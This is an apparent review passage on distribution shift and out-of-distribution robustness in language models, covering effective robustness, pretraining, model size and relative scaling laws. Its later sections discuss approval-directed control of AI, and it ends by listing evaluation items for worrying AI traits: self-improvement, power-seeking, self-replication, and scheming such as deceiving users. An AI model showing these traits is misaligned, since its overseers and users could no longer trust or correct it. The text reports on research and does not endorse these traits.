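# Scaling and out-of-distribution robustness of pretrained language models, from classification to judgments of value and harm

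## Distribution shift and how robustness to it is measured

A language model is a program that predicts text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network that relates every word of a passage to the others. Developers usually train them in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of general text. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as reviews marked as positive or negative. Both stages adjust the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that turn an input into an output.

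A pretrained model can also attempt a task without fine-tuning, which leaves its weights unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes three ways to do this. In zero-shot use, the model gets only a written instruction, such as a request to mark a review as positive or negative. In one-shot use, the prompt also includes one solved example, and in few-shot use it includes several. This is called in-context use because the examples are in the prompt.

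People seldom use a model on text from the same source as the text it learned from. Statisticians call the source of a dataset, with its typical subjects and style, a distribution. Data from the source of the training or fine-tuning examples are in-distribution (ID), data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the difference between the two sources is a distribution shift.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to classify the sentiment of film reviews and then runs it on reviews of toasters. The word "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a toaster. The model's accuracy drops because some of the cues that worked for films now suggest the wrong label, even though its English has not deteriorated.

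Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, measured a shift much like this one. They took more than a hundred systems that other researchers had built to answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They then tested these systems on paragraphs from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. Crowdworkers wrote the questions by the same procedure each time, so only the source of the text changed. On average the systems lost 3.8 F1 points on the newspaper text, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on the product reviews. F1 measures the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also took the test, after practising on 500 examples, and lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. So the new passages were not much harder in themselves, at least for graduate students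 and postdocs.

Distribution shift also affects chatbots, because their users change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, sorted a large collection of real prompts by date, type of user and place. They fine-tuned small open models from 2024 on one group's prompts, tested them on another's, and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on prompts like those in the test. Across 192 such pairings, GPT-4o judged the mismatched model's answer worse in 73% of comparisons on average. Two equally good models would each lose at most half. The 73% measures how often training on the right users' prompts would have produced the better answer, not how much worse the answers became. There is no accuracy to compare before and after the shift, because a chatbot's replies have no single correct version.

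"In-distribution" is less clearly defined for a model that has not been fine-tuned. The pretraining text may well include both film reviews and toaster reviews, and outsiders often cannot check. Classification studies mostly avoid this problem by defining "in-distribution" relative to the fine-tuning set.

### Natural shifts, altered text and adversarial inputs

A natural distribution shift is a difference between two sets of real, unaltered data, such as film reviews and toaster reviews. In a synthetic shift, researchers alter existing test examples by a rule, such as swapping letters, replacing words with synonyms, or adding noise to a photograph. To create adversarial inputs, they search for alterations that make a particular model fail, so the test inputs depend on which model is being tested.

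*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) offers a general definition that covers all of these. Robustness is performance on test pairs of input and correct label that come from a distribution other than the training one, however that other distribution arose. The paper also describes a problem specific to altered text. Researchers who edit an example usually assume that the correct label stays the same, but often it does not. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of several existing techniques, in which a significant portion of the alterations had either changed the correct label or left human raters in disagreement. A model marked wrong on such an example may have answered sensibly. With a natural shift, people label the new examples afresh, which removes this source of error, though labellers still make mistakes.

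It would be convenient if the cheap synthetic tests predicted the results of natural ones. For image classifiers they hardly do. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared models' robustness to corrupted images with their robustness to a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, and found a correlation of only 0.24. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05, which is to say none. (In both cases they had first taken account of how accurate the models were to begin with, by the method explained below.)

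Some test sets fall between the categories. ImageNet-A consists of real, unedited photographs, all of which one particular network misclassified. Weaker networks score close to chance on it. Among stronger networks, each extra point of ordinary accuracy corresponds to a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The filtering made the set hard for one generation of models, and later models improved on it quickly, so large gains on such a set are weak evidence of general robustness.

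### What "more robust" can mean

When researchers call one model more robust than another, they may mean that it has higher OOD accuracy, that it has a smaller gap (ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy), or that it has higher effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on OOD data than its ID accuracy would predict. Papers do not always specify which definition they use, and the choice can reverse a result.

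Taori and colleagues give an example in which one model scores 80% ID and 75% OOD, and another scores 90% ID and 76% OOD. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but its accuracy drops 14 points from ID to OOD, while the first model's drops only 5. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust.

The right measure depends on what it is used for. A company choosing between these two models for its toaster reviews should take the one that scores 76%, and the gap is a poor guide to that decision. More seriously, a program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin scores about 50% on every balanced dataset and so has no gap.

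The gap can also shrink as a model's ordinary accuracy rises, without any special robustness. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new set. The weakest of the models they list fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, a gap of 12.5 points, and the best fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, a gap of 2.9. Across all the models, accuracy on the new set plotted against accuracy on the original lay close to one line. Recht and colleagues described this as robustness improving with accuracy. The following year, three of the four co-wrote the paper with Taori, which treats the same pattern as the baseline that a robust model has to beat.

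### Effective robustness and a worked example

To compute effective robustness, one first needs a large number of ordinary models, with both accuracies measured for each. Plotted with ID accuracy along the bottom and OOD accuracy up the side, the models tend to fall along a line, for reasons that researchers only partly understand. That line is the baseline trend. A model's effective robustness is its height above or below it:

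effective robustness = OOD accuracy − b(ID accuracy)

Here b(x) is the OOD accuracy that the baseline trend predicts for a model whose ID accuracy is x.

The relationship between old and new accuracy cannot stay linear in raw percentages. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues fitted new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points, which works well for the models they had but predicts a negative accuracy for any model below 43%. Transforming both accuracies before fitting the line avoids this problem. Taori and colleagues used the logit, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the accuracy as a fraction and the logarithm is natural. The ratio p/(1−p) is the odds of a correct answer, so 80% accuracy is odds of 4 to 1 and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The fitted line predicts a logit, which is then converted back into a percentage. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted more than 3,000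 trained models and found the linear trends much more exact with the logit, or the similar probit, than with raw accuracies.

Take an invented trend with simple numbers:

logit(OOD accuracy) = logit(ID accuracy) − 0.8

Subtracting 0.8 from a logit multiplies the odds by about 0.45. A model with odds of 4 to 1 on ID data therefore has odds of about 1.8 to 1 on OOD data, or 64% accuracy. The same calculation for two better models gives the rest of the table.

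| ID accuracy | ID logit | Logit minus 0.8 | Predicted OOD accuracy | Gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.59 | 64% | 16 points | 0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.40 | 80% | 10 points | 0 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.14 | 90% | 5 points | 0 |

The gap shrinks by about two thirds from the top row to the bottom, but effective robustness stays at zero because all three models lie exactly on the line. A fourth model with 90% ID accuracy and 84% OOD accuracy would have an effective robustness of about +4 points, because the trend predicts 80% OOD accuracy for it.

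Suppose the three models in the table are small, medium and large versions of the same design. The gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy then shrinks with size, so it is correct to say that larger models degrade less. But these models give no evidence that size adds robustness beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, because their OOD accuracy improved at the usual rate as they got better at the task. "Larger" is also ambiguous, since scale can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation spent on training, and these often rise together.

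The two measures can even give opposite results. A model with 95% ID accuracy and 87% OOD accuracy has a gap of 8 points, narrower than the 90% model's 10 points in the table, but it is two or three points below the line.

The gap also doesn't always shrink as models improve. On the invented trend, it is about 14 points for a model with 30% ID accuracy and about 20 points for one with 60%, and it falls after that. The gap follows the same pattern in the real figures that Recht and colleagues collected for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand categories. An older method without a deep network dropped from 35.1% on the original test set to 24.1% on the new one, a gap of 11.0 points. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, a gap of 12.5 points. One of the best networks of 2018 dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a gap of 10.7 points. Judged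 by the gap, robustness got worse and then better over a decade. But the new test set reduced the three models' odds of a correct answer by similar factors, multiplying them by 0.59, 0.60 and 0.54.

One weakness of effective robustness is that the score depends on which "ordinary" models set the baseline. Scores are also hard to compare across accuracy levels. On the invented trend, being 4 points above the line closes a quarter of the gap for a model at 80% ID accuracy and roughly three quarters of it for a model at 95%. And where ID and OOD accuracy do not follow a shared trend, the measure has no baseline. Miller, Taori and colleagues found no such trend in tissue slides from different hospitals, where models with the same 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

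### The first large test, on images

Taori and colleagues named effective robustness and ran the first large test of it. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions, including seven natural shifts. They set the baseline using only the 78 standard models, which were trained on the usual ImageNet training set and had no feature intended to make them robust. Among these models, ID accuracy accounted for almost all the variation in OOD accuracy on ImageNetV2, the test set that Recht and colleagues had built for ImageNet (r² was 1.00 after rounding). The fit was looser on one set of video frames, with an r² of 0.83.

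Another 86 models did have such a feature, such as training on distorted or adversarial images. On ImageNetV2, most of them were on or near the same line as the other models. Among the more accurate models, most of those clearly above the line had been trained on far more data. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual thousand was 2.1 points above it. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were about 1.5 points above, and one trained on 300 million images from an internal Google collection was 1.1 points above. These gains were small. In the last case, the extra data cut the accuracy drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. Extra data did not always help, since another network trained on the same 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

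Taori and colleagues then shrank the ordinary training set by factors of up to 32. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the same line. Reducing the number of categories had the same result. More of the same data therefore seems to raise accuracy without improving robustness, at least at these sizes, while other data sometimes improves robustness a little as well. They suggested that the diversity or quality of the labels might explain the difference, or that extra data might help only once ordinary accuracy is nearly saturated, but they did not settle the question.

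How far a model can rise above the trend also depends on the shift. By 2020, some models with extra training data scored as much as 29 points above the trend on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

A method can also score above zero while lowering OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues took models trained on adversarial images and tested them on the frame in each short stretch of video where the model did worst. On one of the two video sets, these models averaged 6.7 points above the trend. But adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that the trend predicted low accuracy on the worst frames too. Compared with models of the same architecture trained without it, they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, relative robustness, which is OOD accuracy with a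 method minus OOD accuracy without it. A method worth using should score above zero on both measures.

All these models were image classifiers from 2020 or earlier, and few had the kind of broad pretraining that language models get. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues found that pretrained image models sometimes followed the same line as models trained from scratch and sometimes followed a different one.

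### Why the question extends to judgments of value

People agree less about judgments of value than about sentiment or object recognition, but robustness matters for value judgments because some proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on a model's prediction of what people would approve of. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the general approach as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. A more concrete version is the approval-directed agent, which Paul Christiano developed in the 2010s. Such an agent takes the actions its human overseer would rate most highly. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), an essay that tries to defend the idea without IDA, the training scheme Christiano attached to it, notes that the agent might need billions or trillions of ratings. No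 human could supply that many, so a learned model would have to stand in for the human, and the essay considers what happens when the model's ratings differ from the human's. It also considers plans so novel that the human would not understand them. These plans are far out of distribution, because the model learned from human approval of things that humans did understand. If moral judgments followed a baseline trend, accuracy on familiar cases would predict accuracy on unfamiliar ones. But fitting that trend requires correct answers on both sides of the shift, and nobody has correct answers for a plan that nobody understands.

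## What pretraining changed: the 2020 comparison

Film reviews and reading-comprehension questions have agreed answers both in and out of distribution, so researchers can measure how much performance a model loses when the data shifts. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared pretrained transformers with the older kinds of model they were then replacing, and found that the transformers lost less. Larger pretrained models did not lose less than smaller ones, a finding that people who cite the paper often leave out.

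### Seven datasets and thirteen models

Hendrycks and colleagues created natural distribution shifts from seven existing datasets. They either split a dataset by the source of its text or paired it with a similar dataset.

| Dataset | Task | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | Short snippets by critics against full-length reviews by the public, in both directions |
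| Yelp | Is a restaurant review positive or negative? | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants |
| Amazon | How many stars, from one to five, did the reviewer give? | Five categories of clothing, plus music and films |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences? | Two sources of captions and two of news text |
| ReCoRD | Answer a question about a news article | CNN against the Daily Mail |
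| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Telephone calls, face-to-face conversations and letters |

The thirteen models fell into three groups. The simplest was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. The second group used word2vec or GloVe, which learn a fixed vector (a list of numbers) for each word from a large body of text. Some of these models averaged the vectors, while others passed them to an LSTM, which reads words in order, or to a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of words. In this group, only the word vectors were pretrained, and the rest of the network was trained from scratch.

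The third group was pretrained transformers, in which the whole network comes from pretraining. It included BERT in two sizes, ALBERT (a more compact variant), DistilBERT (a small model trained to imitate BERT) and RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained on about ten times as much text. All of them are very small by present standards. BERT Base has 110 million parameters, BERT Large 340 million and the large RoBERTa about 355 million, while open models had reached 65 billion by 2023.

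### How much the models lost

The most dramatic results were in sentence similarity, where the score is the correlation between a model's ratings and people's, multiplied by 100. An LSTM trained on image captions scored 75.7 on other image captions and 38.3 on video captions. That is a loss of 37 points, or about half the score, though the paper describes it as a decline of over 35%. RoBERTa went from 94.2 to 94.3 in the same comparison, but this was its best result on the task. When trained on headlines and tested on other news sentences, it fell from 91.3 to 75.5. The LSTM's ratings of those sentences had essentially no correlation with people's.

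When BERT Base was trained on MNLI's telephone transcripts, it scored 81.4% on other telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. The paper reports no MNLI results for the older models, so these similar scores may reflect a mild shift rather than a benefit of pretraining. The Yelp shifts were mild, since a convolutional network trained on reviews of American restaurants lost at most two points on other cuisines, about the same as RoBERTa. The Amazon shifts varied more in difficulty. BERT Base did well when trained on reviews of men's clothing and tested on women's, but struggled when trained on baby clothes and tested on music.

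OOD tests that caused only small drops in performance remained common. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, collected 101 pairings of training and test data from language-processing papers of 2020 to 2022 and fine-tuned 19 models on them. In 14 pairings with an OOD test set, at least one model scored above 90% ID and lost no more than three points OOD. They advised researchers to stop using those 14 to study robustness. Many other pairings still caused large drops.

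ReCoRD's Daily Mail questions were probably harder than its CNN questions, so part of the drop from CNN to the Daily Mail reflects the test and not the shift. BERT Base trained on CNN articles fell from 53.2% on CNN to 46.7% on the Daily Mail, but when trained on the Daily Mail it rose from 48.2% on the Daily Mail to 51.8% on CNN. RoBERTa scored between 71.5% and 73.0% in all four combinations of training and test source.

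The paper measured accuracy gaps rather than effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues had not yet published. The film-review results allow a rough check of effective robustness, because models that merely follow a trend like the invented one above all keep the same share of their odds of a correct answer. The table gives each model's ID accuracy, OOD accuracy, and the share of the odds it kept.

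| Model | Trained on IMDb, tested on SST-2 | Odds kept | Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDb | Odds kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9% → 78.3% | 0.59 | 80.6% → 73.9% | 0.68 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 89.9% → 63.7% | 0.20 | 87.5% → 78.0% | 0.51 |
| Convolutional, GloVe | 91.0% → 80.0% | 0.40 | 84.8% → 81.0% | 0.76 |
| BERT Base | 91.8% → 87.6% | 0.63 | 91.9% → 87.5% | 0.62 |
| BERT Large | 92.9% → 88.6% | 0.59 | 93.6% → 88.3% | 0.52 |
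| RoBERTa | 94.3% → 91.0% | 0.61 | 95.6% → 92.8% | 0.59 |

The results differ between the two directions. Among models trained on IMDb, the LSTMs and convolutional networks nearly matched BERT Base on IMDb but scored 5 to 24 points below it on SST-2. The small difference in IMDb accuracy can't explain a difference that large. In the other direction, six of the seven older models kept a larger share of their odds than any pretrained model. RoBERTa still had the smallest gap, at 2.8 points, but its high ID accuracy is enough to explain that. Ten models are too few to fit a trend, and a real trend need not keep the odds share constant, so this comparison is only suggestive.

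### Size, distillation and data

In computer vision, larger models had tended to show smaller gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues found no such pattern for BERT or ALBERT. BERT Large and BERT Base had the same gap when trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, but BERT Large's was wider in the opposite direction (5.3 points against 4.4). BERT Large lost 24.7 points and BERT Base lost 17.1 when trained on headlines and tested on other news sentences.

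This finding concerns the gap between in-distribution and OOD scores, and the larger model often still had the higher OOD score. When trained on CNN and tested on the Daily Mail questions, BERT Large scored 59.8% and BERT Base 46.7%, although BERT Large's gap was 0.8 points wider. The exception was news similarity, where BERT Large scored lower than BERT Base on the OOD sentences, 63.6 against 69.9. Two sizes of BERT and a few of ALBERT were enough to show that size does not always narrow the gap, but not to show what happens over a wide range of sizes, which later studies tested.

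Distillation, the method that produced DistilBERT, seemed to reduce robustness. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points going from CNN to Daily Mail articles, while BERT Base lost 6.6. It also lost 1.9 points on the MNLI letters, where BERT Base gained 0.9. On Yelp it did as well as the others. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that developers who test a compressed model only on in-distribution data may miss such losses.

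RoBERTa was usually the most robust model. The 2020 paper attributed this to what it called one of the largest differences between RoBERTa and BERT Large, RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining data. Because the two models also differed in other ways, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data the way some later experiments did.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs by low confidence

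Some inputs have no correct label. A film-review classifier given a forum post about motorcycles, for example, should ideally abstain. The second half of the paper tests whether a model's confidence can indicate when to abstain. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2 and gave them text from five unrelated datasets, including newsgroup posts and sentences from translation corpora. They measured confidence as the probability a classifier assigned to its chosen label, and treated low confidence as a sign of an OOD input.

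Each classifier's score was the percentage of ordinary film reviews it flagged by mistake when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. Random flagging would give a false-alarm rate of 95%. The bag-of-words model averaged 88% and the word2vec LSTM 92%. On newsgroup posts the bag-of-words model was worse than chance, because it was usually more confident about them than about film reviews. BERT Large did best but still flagged an average of 30.5% of the reviews, followed by BERT Base with 33.0%. RoBERTa averaged 43.0%, and 65% on one set of translation sentences, even though it was the most accurate film-review classifier. On another measure, the chance that a random OOD input gets lower confidence than a random film review, RoBERTa was marginally ahead, at 88.7%.

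Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no refinement of confidence scores can fully fix this. Confidence measures how strongly a classifier favors one label, not whether the input came from a familiar source. A classifier trained on film reviews should have low confidence on a lukewarm review, even though the review is in-distribution. The same classifier may label a complaint about a toaster with high confidence because it contains so many negative words. Using low confidence to flag OOD inputs can also be counterproductive, since a model that generalizes well should be confident on many of them.

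Later detectors mostly use distance instead, flagging an input if the model's internal representation of it is far from those of all the training examples. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) set the threshold to accept 95% of newsgroup posts, which were the familiar inputs. The detector then accepted none of the sentence pairs from an inference dataset when it used RoBERTa without fine-tuning, and 25% when it used the best fine-tuned version. But when the familiar and unfamiliar inputs were news stories on different topics, it accepted at least 84% of the unfamiliar ones without fine-tuning and roughly half with the fine-tuned versions.

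*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) repeated this with LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, detection by confidence missed between 21% and 62% of inputs that were not film reviews, and the largest model did worst. Detection by distance missed under 1%. Larger models did help with new types of request within banking, where the miss rate by distance fell from 59% for the smallest model to 20% for the largest. The general problem remains unsolved. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports a new state of the art for text, but its error rate is still 70% on one translation test. A moral classifier would probably face the harder version of this problem, in which an unfamiliar kind of case is described in familiar prose.

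### Why pretraining might help

Hendrycks and colleagues considered several explanations for the smaller gaps. They rejected the simplest, that pretrained models are just more accurate, because higher accuracy does not reliably bring a smaller gap. The results for the IMDb-trained models support that reasoning, but those for the SST-2-trained models do not.

"Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness" suggests that the amount and diversity of pretraining data might partly explain why pretrained models are more robust. Amount alone can't explain it, because GloVe learned its word vectors from about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT, which was more robust, learned from about 3 billion. The paper also suggests that self-supervised training (learning without human labels, as in pretraining) might itself improve robustness, but its evidence for that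 comes from image models.

The comparison also confounded pretraining with architecture, because the pretrained models were all transformers and the older ones were not. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, separated the two by also training a BERT from scratch. They studied shortcuts, rules that work for most training examples but not in general. In MNLI, when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first. The HANS test set includes pairs that break this rule. For example, "The manager saw the tourists" does not follow from "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists." HANS sentences come from templates, so the shift from MNLI to HANS is not a natural one.

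BERT Base without pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS, which is no better than guessing. With pretraining it scored 62.5%, and RoBERTa Large reached 77.1%. Tu and colleagues traced the improvement to a small number of training examples. Of MNLI's 393,000 examples, 727 contradict the shortcut completely. They removed these first, then examples that contradicted it less fully. Once 6.4% of the training data was gone, most pretrained models were close to guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did no harm. They concluded that pretraining helps a model learn from rare counterexamples, but does not let it extrapolate to patterns missing from its fine-tuning data.

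A second task fits this account less well. In a large set of question pairs from Quora, two questions made of the same words usually mean the same thing. PAWS tests pairs where this rule fails because words have been swapped to change the meaning. The Quora data contain 247 counterexamples to the rule, yet no pretrained model scored above 43% on PAWS, and BERT Base did slightly worse with pretraining than without it. Tu and colleagues argued that the PAWS sentences are more complex and so require more examples. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. This result makes their explanation plausible, but it also means that nobody can tell in advance how many counterexamples are enough.

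Tu and colleagues did not test whether the same mechanism explains the results on captions or film reviews, either. Their findings on model size also differ from those of Hendrycks and colleagues. The gap between MNLI and HANS accuracy shrank from 22 points with BERT Base to 15 with BERT Large. In its passage on pretraining, the survey by Wang and colleagues lists larger size among the things that help, citing Tu and colleagues, but omits the contrary result from Hendrycks and colleagues.

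### Wrong labels in the training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, took ten of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues had used and trained them on SST-2 and IMDb after flipping some of the positive and negative labels. In one of their tables, flipping 30% of the labels lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 94.3% to 69.8%, but lowered the word2vec LSTM's only from 86.3% to 82.9%.

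The evidence is weaker than those numbers make it look. In a second table, which gives each model's maximum accuracy, RoBERTa falls only to 88.7%, still above the LSTM. Mishra and colleagues ranked the models by a score that rewards losing little accuracy as the noise increases. The top model simply combined word2vec vectors, and its best accuracy was only about 81% even with clean labels. The experiment also included a condition with half the labels flipped, which leaves no information in the labels, and every model drops to about 50%. A model that starts with higher accuracy must lose more there, so the score penalizes accuracy, much as the gap can.

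Their test also concerns a different kind of robustness, since the reviews come from the same source throughout and only the training labels are corrupted. It therefore does not contradict the 2020 results on shifted inputs, but it matters for judgments of value, where a larger share of the training labels may be wrong.

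## Does a larger model lose less?

Hendrycks and colleagues did not find that larger models reliably had smaller gaps, but they compared only a few sizes and did not adjust the gaps for ordinary accuracy. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to make that adjustment and compare models that differ in little else.

### Five sizes of BERT at equal accuracy

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, fine-tuned BERT models with 2, 4, 8, 12 and 24 layers, training each one repeatedly on different-sized samples of the same training set. More examples bring higher ID accuracy, so the runs for each model form a curve of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy. At the same ID accuracy, the model with higher OOD accuracy has more effective robustness. The experiments covered 14 datasets and three tasks: sentiment, inference (whether one sentence follows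 from another) and finding the answer to a question in a passage.

In every task, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given ID accuracy. At the same ID accuracy, they had higher average OOD accuracy only in sentiment, and size made almost no difference in inference and question answering. A larger model could still be the better choice for those two tasks, because it can reach a higher ID accuracy and its OOD accuracy rises with it.

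Effective robustness fell with size among models trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. The larger models were more accurate on SST-2 but no more accurate on IMDb. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length, since larger models seem no better than small ones at extending what they learned from SST-2's single sentences to IMDb's full reviews. The 2020 results fit this explanation, because BERT Large kept a smaller share of its odds than BERT Base when moved from SST-2 to IMDb. Cutting the IMDb reviews to the length of SST-2's sentences would test the explanation directly.

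A larger model needs fewer fine-tuning examples to reach a given accuracy, so models compared at equal accuracy differ in both size and exposure to the fine-tuning data. Seeing fewer examples might help the larger model, because it has had less chance to pick up quirks of the training set, but it can also hurt. Among models trained on IMDb, BERT Large was no more robust than BERT Base until ID accuracy reached about 92%. Below that level, BERT Large was trained on fewer than a thousand examples, which Liu and colleagues suspect made training unstable.

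These models are small and old, and even a study of 350 question-answering models varied size only within fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters. In most of the 14 pairings where OOD data no longer caused a large drop, a small model already avoided the drop, so a larger one had little room to improve. They also ran 53 tests of basic skills, such as handling negation, on models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions. Every model scored above 89% on the ordinary test set, but one with 125 million parameters scored only 51% on the skill tests. Larger versions usually did better, but the gains levelled off, and on several tests accuracy fell by 10% from one size to the next.

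### Relative scaling laws

Fine-tuning complicates all of these comparisons. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) left it out and varied computation directly. They trained 255 transformers from scratch, 85 on each of three bodies of text, with budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs (arithmetic operations). At each budget they trained models of several sizes, giving smaller models more text to keep total computation the same, and then used the best size. A common rule of thumb, 20 training tokens per parameter, puts the best sizes at roughly 90 million to 900 million parameters. Frontier developers use at least hundreds of thousands of times as much computation as the largest of these budgets.

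The main measure is loss, which is high when a model gives low probability to the text it should predict, such as the right answer to an exam question. Ordinary scaling laws describe loss as a power law in computation:

E(F) = αF^(−β)

Here F is the computation, α sets the initial loss, and β is the rate of improvement. Held and colleagues divide the loss on one test set, the treatment, by the loss on another, the baseline. The ratio of two power laws is also a power law:

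G(F) = E_treatment(F) / E_baseline(F) = γF^Δβ, with Δβ = β_baseline − β_treatment

If F counts multiples of the smallest budget, γ is the ratio at that budget. When Δβ is negative, the treatment loss falls faster than the baseline loss and the gap narrows. When Δβ is positive, the gap widens, and when it is zero, the ratio stays the same, even though both losses may be falling. Held and colleagues interpret the sign of Δβ only where it is statistically significant at the 5% level.

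Their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, give a worked case. For models trained on a corpus called Nemotron-CC, loss on science and technology questions (STEM) fell from 2.45 at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.56 at 10^20. Loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio of humanities to STEM therefore fell from 1.29 to 1.03, and

Δβ = ln(1.03 / 1.29) / ln(100) ≈ −0.05

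An exponent of −0.05 looks tiny, but it means that each tenfold increase in computation cut the ratio by about a tenth.

The same case shows why nobody should extend such a law very far. At this rate, the ratio would reach 1 at about 2 × 10^20 FLOPs, only twice the largest budget, and the humanities' lead over STEM would then keep growing. The trend probably won't continue at this rate. Held and colleagues recommend treating these laws as diagnostics rather than as fundamental.

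A narrowing ratio also doesn't imply effective robustness. If both losses are power laws in computation, each is a power law in the other. Here, humanities loss is proportional to STEM loss raised to the power of about 1.5. On logarithmic axes, models of every size then lie on one line, with larger models further along it. In the same way, the gap shrank across the invented small, medium and large models while their effective robustness stayed at zero.

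### Subjects converge, dialects do not

On MMLU, the gaps between STEM and the other subject groups narrowed on all three corpora. The table shows the percentage by which each group trailed STEM at the smallest and largest budgets. The Common Pile contains openly licensed and public-domain text, DCLM contains filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC contains web pages and machine-generated rewordings of them.

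| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 29% → under 5% | 16% → under 5% | 19% → under 5% |
| DCLM | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → 0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → 0% | 8% → 0% |

(The figures for Nemotron-CC seem to count from the humanities side. In the worked case, STEM loss starts about 22% below humanities loss and ends 3% below it.)

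The comparison here is between subjects that the pretraining text covers well and subjects that it covers less well. No subject is strictly in-distribution, because nobody fine-tuned the models and the pretraining text touches on every subject. Additional computation helped more on the subjects covered less well.

The second case study, on varieties of English, had different results. Held and colleagues measured how well the models predicted written texts from the International Corpus of English, which sampled each country's English by the same rules. Loss fell for every country. Relative to American English, however, Canadian English improved by 0.3 to 0.5% with each tenfold increase in computation, Singaporean English hardly changed, Nigerian English fell behind by 0.3 to 0.8%, and Sri Lankan English fell behind by 0.5 to 0.9%. Nigerian and Singaporean English began within a point of each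 other on the Common Pile, but at 10^20 FLOPs Singaporean English was about 2% behind American English and Nigerian English about 5%.

The rate of change correlated with the number of English speakers a country had online when researchers collected the corpus, with a coefficient of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten countries, depending on the training text. This is plausibly because models with more capacity make better use of their training text, and some countries supply more of it than others. But countries with many English speakers online also differ from the rest in wealth and schooling, and ten countries are too few to rule out other explanations. Prediction loss is also an indirect measure of harm to users, and nobody has shown how much worse a chatbot serves a Nigerian user whose English it predicts 5% less well.

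Held and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of training text separately, and found that only model size substantially changed the gaps between countries. When they enlarged the model and kept the amount of text fixed, the countries' relative positions shifted much as before. When they gave a 40-million-parameter model more text from the same source, the losses for all countries fell in parallel, so the gaps stayed about the same. This resembles what Taori and colleagues found when they shrank ImageNet's training set.

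### What the AI-risk items measure

The third case study seems closest to judgments of value. Held and colleagues took questions from a large collection that Anthropic produced with the help of language models. In each question, one of the possible answers matches a worrying trait. The researchers sorted 28 traits into five groups.

- Self-improvement covers wanting more computing power, parameters or intelligence.
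- Influence covers wanting popularity, wealth or power.
- Self-replication includes wanting to build other AIs with the same goals.
- Scheming includes being willing to deceive users in order to help them.
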